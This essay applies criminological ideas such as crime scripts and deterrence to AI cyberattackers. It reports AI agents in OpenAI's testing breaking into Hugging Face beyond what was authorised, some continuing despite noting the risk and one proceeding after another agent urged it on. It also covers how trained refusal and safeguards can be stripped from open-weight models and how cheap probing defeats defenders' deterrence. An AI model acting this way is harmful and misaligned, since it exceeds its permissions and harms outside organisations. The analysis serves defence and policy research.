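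Human attackers can lose time even to decoys they can't identify. *Rouxii* cites an experiment with 130 professional security testers in which those who heard that decoys might be present made less progress and put in more effort. The children on the English buses faced similar uncertainty, since they knew that some cameras existed but not where they were. An AI attacker could respond to that uncertainty by checking everything it finds. The checks would slow it down but would not discourage it as they might a person, and each one would give the defenders another chance to notice it.

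## Narrow skills and broad ones

Getting into an unfamiliar system is usually only one step in a crime. A thief who has copied a company's files still has to turn them into money. Criminologists use the term "crime script" for the full sequence of steps in an offence, from preparation to disposing of the proceeds. An offender who loses his usual method can switch to another only if he can carry out every step himself or find someone to help.

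In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from researchers who were simulating how people understand stories. People know what to do in a restaurant because they know its script, which is to go in, sit down, order, eat, pay and leave. Crimes also have scripts, and each scene in them needs a cast, props and a location.

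One of Cornish's examples is "ringing", in which thieves disguise stolen cars and sell them. After some preparation, they steal a car, hide it, disguise it, market it and dispose of it. If there are two ways to carry out each of these five scenes, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 routes through the crime, though Cornish expects offenders to rely on a few that they have tried before.

Suppose better locks rule out one of the two ways of stealing the car. Sixteen routes through the script remain, but a gang that has learned one way to do each scene knows only one route. If the locks block it, the gang needs new tools, practice or a new partner. If the locks rule out both ways of stealing the car, nobody can complete the script, however good they are at the other four scenes.

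Cornish expects experienced offenders to have alternatives ready for setbacks they can foresee, and beginners to have much less detailed scripts. He suggests this difference affects how likely displacement is.

Cornish offered the crime script as a metaphor, not as an account of how offenders think. Ekblom and Gill (2015) object in *Rewriting the Script* that the psychological theory behind crime scripts was unclear and too narrow for the research that now relies on it. The list of steps is still useful for studying an AI attacker, whether or not the software resembles a human mind, because a stolen car needs a new identity whether a person or an AI steals it.

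### Versatile offenders and difficult crimes

Research on criminal careers finds that many people with long records have committed several kinds of crime, which counts against the idea that offenders have narrow skills. In 1988 Farrington, Snyder and Finnegan studied the court records of nearly 70,000 young offenders in Arizona and Utah. They found a great deal of versatility, and classed only about a fifth of the offenders as specialists.

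Most of these offences take little skill. Almost anyone can steal from a shop or smash a car window, so lack of skill can't be the main reason a shoplifter doesn't switch to stealing from cars. Effort, fear or lack of interest would explain it better.

Criminal records may also make offenders look more skilled than they are. A man with convictions for burglary, car theft and robbery may have been the lookout each time. Cornish argues that versatility is partly a response to local demand. When a crime needs more people than are available, the organisers use the same few people more often or accept anyone who can fill in.

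Difficult crimes, however, require skills that most offenders lack. Few burglars could give a stolen car a convincing new identity, and few car thieves could break into a company's network. Skills do carry over between similar crimes. In the 1980s, some "phone phreaks", who had learned to use the telephone system secretly and without paying, moved into computer hacking, where free and secret calls were very useful. Lack of skill therefore probably limits displacement most when the new crime is difficult, which is also where an attacker with many skills would have the greatest advantage over a person.

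### Buying the missing skill

Criminals can also buy skills they lack, and cybercriminals often do. LockBit's affiliates relied on its core team for software and negotiation. Other specialists, known as initial access brokers, break into networks and sell the access. An affiliate who can't get past a new defence may be able to buy a way around it.

This trade already makes narrow skills less of a limit on displacement online, but the buyer has to find a seller he trusts. An AI attacker that has the skill itself doesn't need a seller.

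A case from May 2026 shows how much of a script can remain after AI has helped with one difficult step. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent cybercriminals who planned a mass attack together. They had found a flaw in a popular tool for administering computers that the tool's maker didn't know about, known as a "zero-day". Google's analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the attack, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, but only with a valid username and password, which somebody still had to steal. Google alerted the vendor and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

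Criminals now buy AI from each other. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that some steal access to paid AI services and sell it to other users. Attackers have also run AI systems on companies' cloud accounts, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges for a single day. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, hackers also use specialised software and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models, and abuse free trials to keep their costs down. A criminal who once needed a programmer, a translator and a network specialist may now need only a model, but he depends heavily on whoever supplies it.

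### Many skills in one system

In October 2026 the security company TrendAI analysed servers that attackers had left exposed and found an operation against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the attackers' platform divided the work among 44 agents. The platform covered nearly every step of an attack, from finding weaknesses to removing data and writing reports, and could produce fake login pages in Japanese. It tested the defences of at least 19 organisations in a short period and produced a report on each in the same format.

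TrendAI examined two other operations in which people did much more of the work themselves. One operator stole land records, passwords and emails in a 24-day campaign, using AI to speed up planning and write tools. The other, an experienced hacker, used it only to develop tools and scripts. Many attackers who use AI evidently still depend on their own skill.

The criminal who set up credential-stealing agents in a cloud system may have contributed much less. CyberInsider reports that, once inside, he combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions.

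A person usually needs practice to learn a new method, but an AI model can sometimes learn one from a file. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hackers have experimented with a plug-in meant to help a model examine code as an experienced specialist would. The plug-in contains knowledge from more than 85,000 real security flaws that a Chinese website collected between 2010 and 2016. Google does not report how well it worked. An operator could give the same file to every copy of an AI attacker at once.

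A simple calculation shows how broad skill would affect displacement. Take a script with five scenes and two methods for each, and suppose an attacker has the same chance, *s*, of being able to carry out any given method. If these chances are independent, the probability that it can complete the crime by at least one route is

$$P = \left(1-(1-s)^2\right)^5$$

An attacker with a 50 percent chance for each method completes the crime 24 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance completes it 95 percent of the time. If a preventive measure blocks one method in one scene, these probabilities fall to 16 and 86 percent. That cuts the less skilled attacker's chance of success by a third, but the more skilled attacker's by only 9 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but an attacker that has mastered more methods loses less when one of them stops working.

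### Patches that become attacks

The system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent could work out attacks from software patches, a skill few human criminals have. A patch changes the code where the flaw was, so an expert can compare the old and new versions to work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it. Otto explains that exploit_agent continuously compared versions of widely used software, inferred what each change revealed, wrote an attack and launched it. It combined several agents and used both leading commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

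A patch protects the companies that install it but, unlike a lock on a house, it can also teach an attacker like exploit_agent a new way to attack those that don't. Hardening could therefore cause displacement even if the attacker had no alternative method in mind beforehand.

Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. A configuration file had an instruction to enter access keys there instead of in a chat. The server also held tools for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing hidden access points on websites. One script erased rival attackers' scripts.

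Otto describes the operation as automated from end to end. But the passage he quotes from Google mentions only automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is only part of a crime script. The passage leaves open who chose the French websites and what happened to the stolen data. According to Matthews, Google also did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

Others who tried to turn patches into attacks often failed. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. AI can evidently produce new methods faster than it can produce good ones. But a working exploit is easy to copy, so a few successes among hundreds of failures could cause a lot of damage.

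### Attacks in Switzerland and tests in Britain

In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications. Two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption, and nobody knows who was responsible. These figures can't establish a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company may never notice a failed attack.

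The Swiss cybersecurity agency says that such agents switch methods when defences respond, which is displacement by method. Italy's security incident team says the agents it has observed adapt within seconds, whereas a street robber who met a new screen in a London post office had to work out another approach before he returned. But neither agency says how often a switch led to a successful attack, or whether an agent that failed at one company moved on to another.

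Tests provide better measurements of skill, though not of displacement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimates how long an attack would take a human expert and checks whether a model can complete it. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that in spring 2026 the institute estimated that leading models could complete attacks that take people about three hours, up from an earlier forecast of one hour. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had been about 30 minutes when it came out. These estimates were for models limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and models could complete longer attacks when the institute let them use more.

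The three-hour figure is probably out of date. In September, Unit 42 described a break-in in which AI agents did work that it estimated would have taken people about two weeks. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the three-hour figure comes from controlled tests and the two-week estimate from a single successful case.

Most of the real attacks have needed only ordinary methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems with no login. TrendAI described the attackers' work in Japan as still "looking for unlocked doors". These cases are good evidence that AI attackers can quickly try known methods on many targets, but much weaker evidence that they could switch to a completely different kind of crime after defenders had blocked the easy methods.

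### Good at most steps is not enough

An attacker with many skills can still fail because it lacks one. Suppose the attacker with a 90 percent chance of carrying out any given method had only a 10 percent chance with each of the two methods in one scene. Its chance of completing the script would fall from 95 to 18 percent, below that of the attacker with a 50 percent chance with every method.

AI models have uneven abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that leading models were very good at spotting flaws in a program's logic, such as the exception that let criminals bypass two-factor authentication. Conventional scanning tools often miss these flaws because the program appears to work correctly. But the models struggled with the complicated rules that large companies use to decide which employees can do what. Such rules could in principle help a company, but their complexity also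 causes mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and newer models may already handle the rules better.

Physical work is a more lasting weakness for an AI attacker. Software can advertise a stolen car, but it can't hide or repaint the car, plug a device into a computer in a locked room, or collect a parcel. An AI attacker with money could pay someone to do these things, but it would face the same problems of recruitment and trust as a human criminal. This weakness restricts displacement from computer crime to other kinds of crime far more than displacement from one computer to another.

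### A thousand copies of the same expert

The members of a hacking gang usually differ in education and habits, but copies of an AI model have the same training, so what one copy doesn't know, the others probably don't either. Giving the copies different roles, as a platform with 44 agents does, directs their attention to different problems but doesn't by itself give them different knowledge.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a set of companies. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten copies that each attack every company will get into about 65 percent of them. But if the model always succeeds against a tenth of the companies and never against the rest, ten copies or a thousand will still get into only 10 percent.

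Real models fall between these extremes. A model often approaches a problem differently on a second attempt, and the UK institute found that models complete longer attacks when given more tokens, which suggests that persistence overcomes some failures. But the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues released struggled with Windows command lines on machine after machine. All its copies relied on the same model, so more copies would not have supplied the missing skill.

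A shared blind spot could limit displacement considerably. If a defence happens to exploit one, an attacker that fails at the first company will fail at every other company that uses it. Human burglars differ more, so one of them is likely to find a way in eventually. But shared training also helps the attacker, because a method that works for one copy should work for all of them, and an operator can use it against thousands of companies before anyone publishes a fix.

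Operators can also use more than one model, as Exploit_agent did. Two models from different developers should share fewer weaknesses than two copies of the same model. They may still share some, because developers train on much of the same public text. Every model may be weak on a system that little has been written about.

### Removing the skill from the model

An AI developer can reduce a skill in every copy of a model before releasing it, which police can't do with burglars. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

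The new model gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. General ability at programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining gain, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse for everyone.

Yet the share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and failures add up over a long script. If the test score were the chance of completing each step of a five-step attack, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 percent. If the model could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the overall chance would fall only from 96 to 83 percent. The effect of the removal therefore depends on whether it created blind spots, which no number of attempts would overcome, or just made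 the model less reliable, and a single test score can't show which happened.

It may also be possible to restore the skill. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now train it further on the missing material. An operator might not need to, because a collection of past security flaws, like the Chinese plug-in, could supply some of the same knowledge while the model is running. Needing either one is still an obstacle, and it might stop casual criminals like those who gave up on booters when they had to pay in Bitcoin.

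A more determined operator could choose another model. Removing attack skills from Kimi resembles hardening a single target, because it may shift criminals to a competitor's product without reducing the number of attacks. Removal would be more effective if the developers of all the most capable models did the same, particularly those that publish their weights.

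## Fear of punishment, motive and restraint

People hold back from many crimes they have the skill to commit, and fear of arrest is the reason criminologists have studied most. This limit may still apply to an AI attacker. The AI has no freedom or reputation to lose, but its operator can go to prison, and people also hold back for reasons unrelated to fear.

### The expected penalty

Economists write the expected penalty for a crime as

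$$\text{expected penalty} = p \times F$$

where *p* is the chance of capture and *F* is what the punishment would cost the offender. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of capture, and the punishment would be as bad for him as losing $20,000. The expected penalty is $1,000, and the theft makes sense only if the gain, less that $1,000, beats his outside option.

In this formula, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *F*. To separate the two, Durlauf and Nagin compare policies that hold the chance of capture multiplied by sentence length constant, so that more arrests go with shorter sentences. Real offenders respond much more to the chance of capture than to the length of the sentence. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the research and concludes that certainty of capture deters crime more effectively than severe punishment.

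Longer sentences have mostly done little to deter crime. Florida's courts punish people much more harshly once they turn 18, yet a careful study of individual records found almost no drop in offending at that age. Tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did somewhat better. People whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one strike fewer.

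Putting more police on the street, by contrast, consistently reduces crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, which would explain the difference, since a patrol does little to stop a fraudster. Most hackers never see a patrol either, so fear of punishment was probably a weak limit on online crime even before AI.

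Part of the reason why certainty matters more is that an arrest can be costly even if no sentence follows. The offender may lose his job, and his family may find out. A slightly fuller formula is

$$\text{expected penalty} = p\,(A + qS)$$

where *A* is the cost of the arrest itself, *q* is the chance that an arrest leads to prison, and *S* is the cost of the prison sentence. Take *p* as 5 percent, *A* as $10,000, *q* as 30 percent and *S* as $20,000. The expected penalty is then $800. Doubling the sentence raises it to $1,100, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $1,600. (Offenders may also give little weight to years in prison that are a long way off.)

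For the AI attacker itself, *A* and *S* are both zero, so neither longer sentences nor more arrests would make any difference to it.

### Protection by mistake

Fear also helps explain why a measure's benefits often spread beyond the targets it covers. Offenders may know a measure exists but think it reaches further than it does, as the children on the English buses did. A university library's electronic security system could not detect stolen audiovisual cassettes, yet Clarke and Weisburd report that thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books. At a university with four car parks, a new camera system covered only three. Theft and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65 in a year, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that the fall was just as large in the fourth car park.

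The most extreme case is Caller ID, which shows people the caller's number. After it became available in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20 percent, although only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device and callers could not tell which ones.

Sometimes crime falls before a measure has started. Smith, Clarke and Pease, in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, found 52 evaluations detailed enough to show when the fall began, and in 22 of them it began too early for the measure to have caused it directly. In the English town of Burnley, crime started falling a month before the first street camera went up, and the last three-quarters of the cameras reduced it very little further. Offenders may have heard that cameras were coming, but this is only one of ten possible explanations that Smith and colleagues list. Authorities also tend to act when crime is unusually high,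 so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

These mistakes don't always last. Clarke and Weisburd mention crackdowns on drunk driving that lost their effect as drivers learned how small the risk really was.

### How cheap tests expose a bluff

Suppose there are 1,000 possible targets, and 50 of them have a hidden alarm that leads to an arrest. Attacking an unprotected target brings in $1,000. Attacking a protected one brings in nothing and costs a human thief $5,000 in punishment. If he believes that a share *p* of the targets have alarms, an attempt is worth making when

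$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000 > p \times 5{,}000$$

which is true if *p* is below one in six. (This leaves out his search costs and outside option.) The true share is one in twenty, so a thief who knew it would go ahead. If publicity has convinced him that half the targets have alarms, he stays away from all of them, and 50 alarms protect 950 targets that have none.

A thief who overestimates the risk of arrest has no safe way to discover his mistake. The only real test is to attempt a theft, which could get him arrested, and the more he overestimates the risk, the less willing he is to try. He may hear that other thieves got away with it, but he can't be sure they are telling the truth or that he would be as lucky.

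Now suppose that an AI attacker loses only a copy of itself when it hits an alarm, and that a new copy costs $2. It can try 200 of the targets and expect to lose about ten copies, or $20. The number will vary by chance but will seldom be below 4 or above 16, so the attacker can estimate that between 2 and 8 percent of targets have alarms, far fewer than half. If its tests also show what protected targets have in common, it can avoid them. Otherwise it can attack all the remaining targets, because the average risk is low. Either way, the unprotected targets no longer benefit from the human thief's overestimate of the risk.

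An attacker that stands to lose $2 instead of $5,000 hardly needs to know the risk, because attempts are worth making until about 998 of the 1,000 targets have alarms.

The argument is weaker when the consequences come late or without explanation. A bank may trace stolen money weeks after the theft, and an attacker whose copies stop responding may not learn what stopped them. Testing a measure can also alert defenders. An AI attacker may also have read exaggerated publicity about a measure, and may not check it if there are easier targets elsewhere. So it would probably overestimate a measure's reach less often than a person would, but it would still do so sometimes.

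Defenders could hide which targets are protected. Clarke and Weisburd discuss trackers that police can switch on when somebody reports a car stolen. Owners who buy one like to advertise it on the car, which helps thieves find a car without one. Clarke and Weisburd suggest fitting the trackers free of charge to randomly chosen cars and telling only the police which ones. Hiding protection this way would stop an AI attacker from picking out the unprotected targets. However, an attacker that had learned the average risk would respond only to that average, so defenders would lose the extra deterrence they get when offenders overestimate the risk.

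Offenders can misjudge rewards as well as risks. After Australian banks greatly improved their security in the late 1980s, robberies of shops, petrol stations and betting shops fell too. Many robbers may have concluded that robbery in general was no longer worthwhile. An attacker that could easily test a few betting shops would have found them as easy to rob as before.

### Giving up when punishment plays no part

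Displacement can be limited even where nobody fears punishment. The best evidence comes from suicide in England and Wales, where it stopped being a crime in 1961. As suppliers withdrew poisonous domestic gas, annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*).

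Gas accounted for 40 percent of the 1963 total, or about 2,290 deaths. If none of those deaths had shifted to other methods and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen to about 3,430. The actual total was about 260 higher, which would mean that displacement offset roughly one-ninth of the expected reduction. This estimate is rough because the number of other suicides might have changed anyway.

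The pattern was less clear elsewhere. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the overall suicide rate fell by a third in England and Wales during the 1960s and by 10 percent in Scotland, but rose by 31 percent in the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), argue that an unrelated rise in suicides by other methods hid the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands. Lim and colleagues also attribute such rises to wider trends. They may well be right, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries counted in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of published reviews, so some displacement remains possible, though it can't have been large in England and Wales.

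Neither fear of arrest nor a weak motive can explain this. A more likely explanation is that suicidal crises are often brief, and many people do not look for another method when the one they had in mind is unavailable. Most people whom a safer gas supply saved probably did not die by suicide later.

### Hijackers who changed their methods

Political violence is different, because the people behind it often keep the same aim for years. In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began screening passengers with metal detectors. Enders and Sandler analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They found that hijackings fell after screening began, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

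*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains the shift by the fact that other hostage-taking can bring the same rewards as hijacking, namely ransom money, the release of prisoners and a great deal of publicity. The new attacks were also deadlier, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Later some hijackers found weapons that metal detectors could not pick up, and hijackings rose again for a time. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, there were fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats elsewhere.

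Attackers may have replaced every hijacking that airport security prevented with another kind of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport security and found, on average, about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds in each period. The combined effect was not statistically significant. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* also describes a one-for-one shift.

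But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not really five separate tests. Other terrorism might have increased in the 1970s even without airport screening, and suicides by other methods might have increased in the Netherlands even without safer gas. Enders and Sandler also found that not all other attacks increased, since incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings after airports installed metal detectors. The studies are good evidence that some committed attackers changed their methods, and weaker evidence that the increase in other methods fully offset the decrease in the blocked ones.

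An attacker therefore seems more likely to be displaced if it remains committed to its aim after losing an opportunity, and if something else would serve that aim equally well.

An AI attacker gets its aim from its instructions and training, and that aim doesn't fade from one day to the next. OpenAI investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents rarely gave up on their test, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. They didn't need a criminal motive to do this. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward, who thought the agent had not really gone rogue because it "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied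 that attacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do it.

This persistence is more like the hijackers' than like that of a person in a crisis, but it isn't fixed. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and a budget or time limit can also end an attack. A developer who taught models when to give up would reduce displacement as a side effect. But an operator who wanted attacks to continue could restart the agent.

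### What discovery would cost an AI attacker

If an AI attacker is discovered, defenders may disconnect it, or the company that supplies its model may close the account. Either could stop the attacker before it finishes the job, so caution can be useful to it even though it has no fear.

How much reason an AI attacker has to be cautious depends on what it would lose if discovered. Another copy of the software costs very little. Criminals already replace lost accounts by stealing access or abusing free trials, and an attacker running on its operator's own machines has no account to lose. Access deep inside a company's network is worth more, because another copy would have to break in again.

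The most valuable thing an AI attacker risks losing may be its method. Suppose a secret flaw lets it into 1,000 companies, and each break-in carries a 1 percent chance that somebody notices the flaw and gets it fixed everywhere. If it attacks the companies one at a time, it can expect to reach only about 100. It could work more quietly, but it could also attack all 1,000 on the same night, before a fix is ready. The threat of discovery might therefore make it hurry instead of holding back. Google observed that the automated tools it studied gave up stealth for speed, which would fit this explanation, though Google did not establish why they did so.

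For people, the speed of punishment seems to matter less than its certainty but more than its severity, according to Tyler (2024). With an AI attacker, a quick response matters simply because it leaves less time to do damage. The agents that Unit 42 described in September needed less than ten hours for an entire break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

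Criminologists call it incapacitation when prison prevents crimes by keeping the offender off the street. It works on a burglar because there is only one of him. Shutting down one copy of an AI attacker leaves the others running. To get the same effect, defenders would need to stop all the copies or take away something they all depend on.

### The operator can still go to prison

The formula for the expected penalty still applies to anyone who deliberately starts an AI attacker. He might even face a greater risk than an ordinary thief, because he can commit so many more crimes. Suppose each attack carries a one in a thousand chance that police trace it to him. After ten attacks his chance of arrest is about 1 percent. After 1,000 attacks it is

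$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This could frighten a cautious person out of starting, or persuade him to attack fewer targets, but it is less likely to stop him from moving between targets. If 500 of the companies on his list improve their defences and he replaces them with 500 others, he still makes 1,000 attacks and his chance of arrest is still 63 percent. If he thought the risk worth taking before, he has no new reason to stop. A burglar usually thinks he is taking a greater risk when he moves to an unfamiliar neighbourhood, but the operator can switch targets without going anywhere.

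Fear of punishment could still limit displacement to some targets. An attack on a hospital or a power company, for example, would bring a much larger police investigation, so an operator might instruct his software to avoid such targets. This would work only if the software followed the instruction and could recognise a hospital's network when it found one.

It is unclear how likely police are to catch such people. Google named no group or state behind the attacks on French websites, and nobody knows who was responsible for the attacks in Switzerland. AI agents leave plenty of traces, but many of these point to the model and not to the person using it. If Nagin's conclusion also applies to operators, tracing more of them would deter more attacks than lengthening their sentences. Neither would do much to deter an operator whose government protects him.

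When nobody intended an attack, legal pressure falls on the company that ran the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It presents these steps as a response to the incident, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of legal action contributed.

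### Trained refusal

People also hold back from crime because they think it is wrong. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is trained refusal, where the developer has trained the system to decline harmful requests. Refusal doesn't depend on the chance of capture, so it could hold even when an attack is certain to go undetected. It should also cause less displacement than a lock does, since a model that refuses to break into one company because break-ins are harmful should refuse to break into the next one too.

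The July 2026 incident shows that this restraint exists but can fail. OpenAI was testing its agents under reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face, and about 700 took part, according to Forlini. Some noted that their actions were unauthorised or risky but continued. Others refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". One agent hesitated but continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

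That some agents refused did not prevent the break-in. Suppose each copy of a model refuses a certain request 99 times out of 100, and each decides independently. If 100 copies receive the request, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

One copy that complies may be enough, especially if it can pass on what it finds. Copies of the same model are not fully independent, so they may all refuse certain requests. But the agents in July behaved differently from one another in much the same situation, which suggests that one copy's refusal doesn't guarantee that the next will refuse.

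Safeguards around a model can make it much less likely to attack. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the systems around it while working on the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This is encouraging, but it comes from one company's test of one kind of behaviour, and a 100-fold reduction would still leave some attacks if there were enough attempts.

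It also suggests how much restraint a user could remove without changing the model. Someone who runs a model on his own computers can leave out the developer's instructions, filters and monitoring. That leaves only the tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model's weights. If the developer has published the weights, further training can weaken or remove that too, just as it might restore a skill that the developer had left out. This takes some skill and computing power, but far less than building a model, and only one person has to do it, because he can then share the altered model with others who could not have made it themselves.

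For these reasons, trained refusal is probably a weak limit on a determined operator who can get a capable open model. It should work better against casual users, many of whom presumably would not look for an altered model after a chatbot refused. This difference would largely disappear if altered models became as easy to use as ordinary ones.

Some attackers don't need to alter the model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, hackers manipulated the company's ordinary product into doing most of the hacking. A model has to judge a request partly by what the user tells it, and an authorised test of a company's defences looks very much like a real break-in.

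The same uncertainty causes trouble for defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, it could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. If a company could switch models during an emergency, an attacker with time to prepare probably could too.

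## Limits that lie outside the attacker

Some limits apply to any attacker, human or AI. Even an operator who fears nobody, and whose model never refuses a request, needs a target and computers to run his software on. If he wants money, he also needs a way to receive it.

### When no other target will do

An attacker can move only to a target that serves the same aim. *Reorienting Crime Prevention Research and Policy* (Weisburd, 1997) describes a study of bank security in which gangs of robbers seldom switched to convenience stores and petrol stations. The gangs could presumably have robbed a petrol station, but it didn't hold enough money for them. An AI attacker that costs little to run might accept smaller takings than a gang would, so more targets would suit it.

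The fewer targets an attacker needs, the more potential targets must be hardened before it runs out of alternatives. Suppose a ransomware group attacks ten companies a year and 1,000 would suit it. If 990 of them improve their defences enough to keep it out, the group can still attack the other ten, so the number of attacks doesn't change. Each further company that improves its defences then prevents one attack a year.

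A spy may need only one weak target. If five suppliers hold the same aircraft design and four are secure, the spy can steal it from the fifth. Similarly, one neglected computer in a company may let an intruder into an otherwise well-maintained network.

Protecting the last few targets is easier when somebody can change all of them at once. British gas suppliers did this by removing carbon monoxide from the gas they sent to every home. Software makers can do something similar, because a flaw in a web browser is the same on every computer that runs it, and one update can remove it.

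### Can defenders find every flaw?

Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens as attackers and defenders both spend more on finding flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. When both sides spend little, they will probably find different flaws, so extra spending by both helps the attacker. When both spend a lot, the defender may find every flaw, in which case the attacker's extra spending is wasted.

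Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, offers a partial test. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company fixed 22 flaws in one version with help from an Anthropic model, then 271 more in Firefox 150 with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

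The fall from 271 to 81 could mean that Firefox is running out of flaws. Suppose each search misses the same share *m* of the flaws present, and that Firefox had *N* flaws before the first search. The two searches then find

$$N(1-m) = 271 \quad\text{and}\quad Nm(1-m) = 81$$

Dividing the second by the first gives *m* ≈ 0.30 and *N* ≈ 386, so about 35 flaws would remain.

That estimate is probably too low. The searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of computing, and the calculation leaves out flaws that neither model can recognise. Firefox also keeps changing, and Murphy and Stone point out that even repairs can introduce new flaws. The figures are therefore compatible with Holley's view but don't establish it.

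Keeping up with security flaws takes a lot of work. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's engineers spend 27 percent of their effort fixing them, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June.

### Repairs lag behind discoveries

Project Glasswing gives selected organisations Anthropic's most capable models to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic says the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that its scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. People have so far rated more than 33,000 of these as serious, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

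Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source flaws, and the security company VulnCheck analysed that ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines VulnCheck's figures with those in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

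| Open-source findings, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

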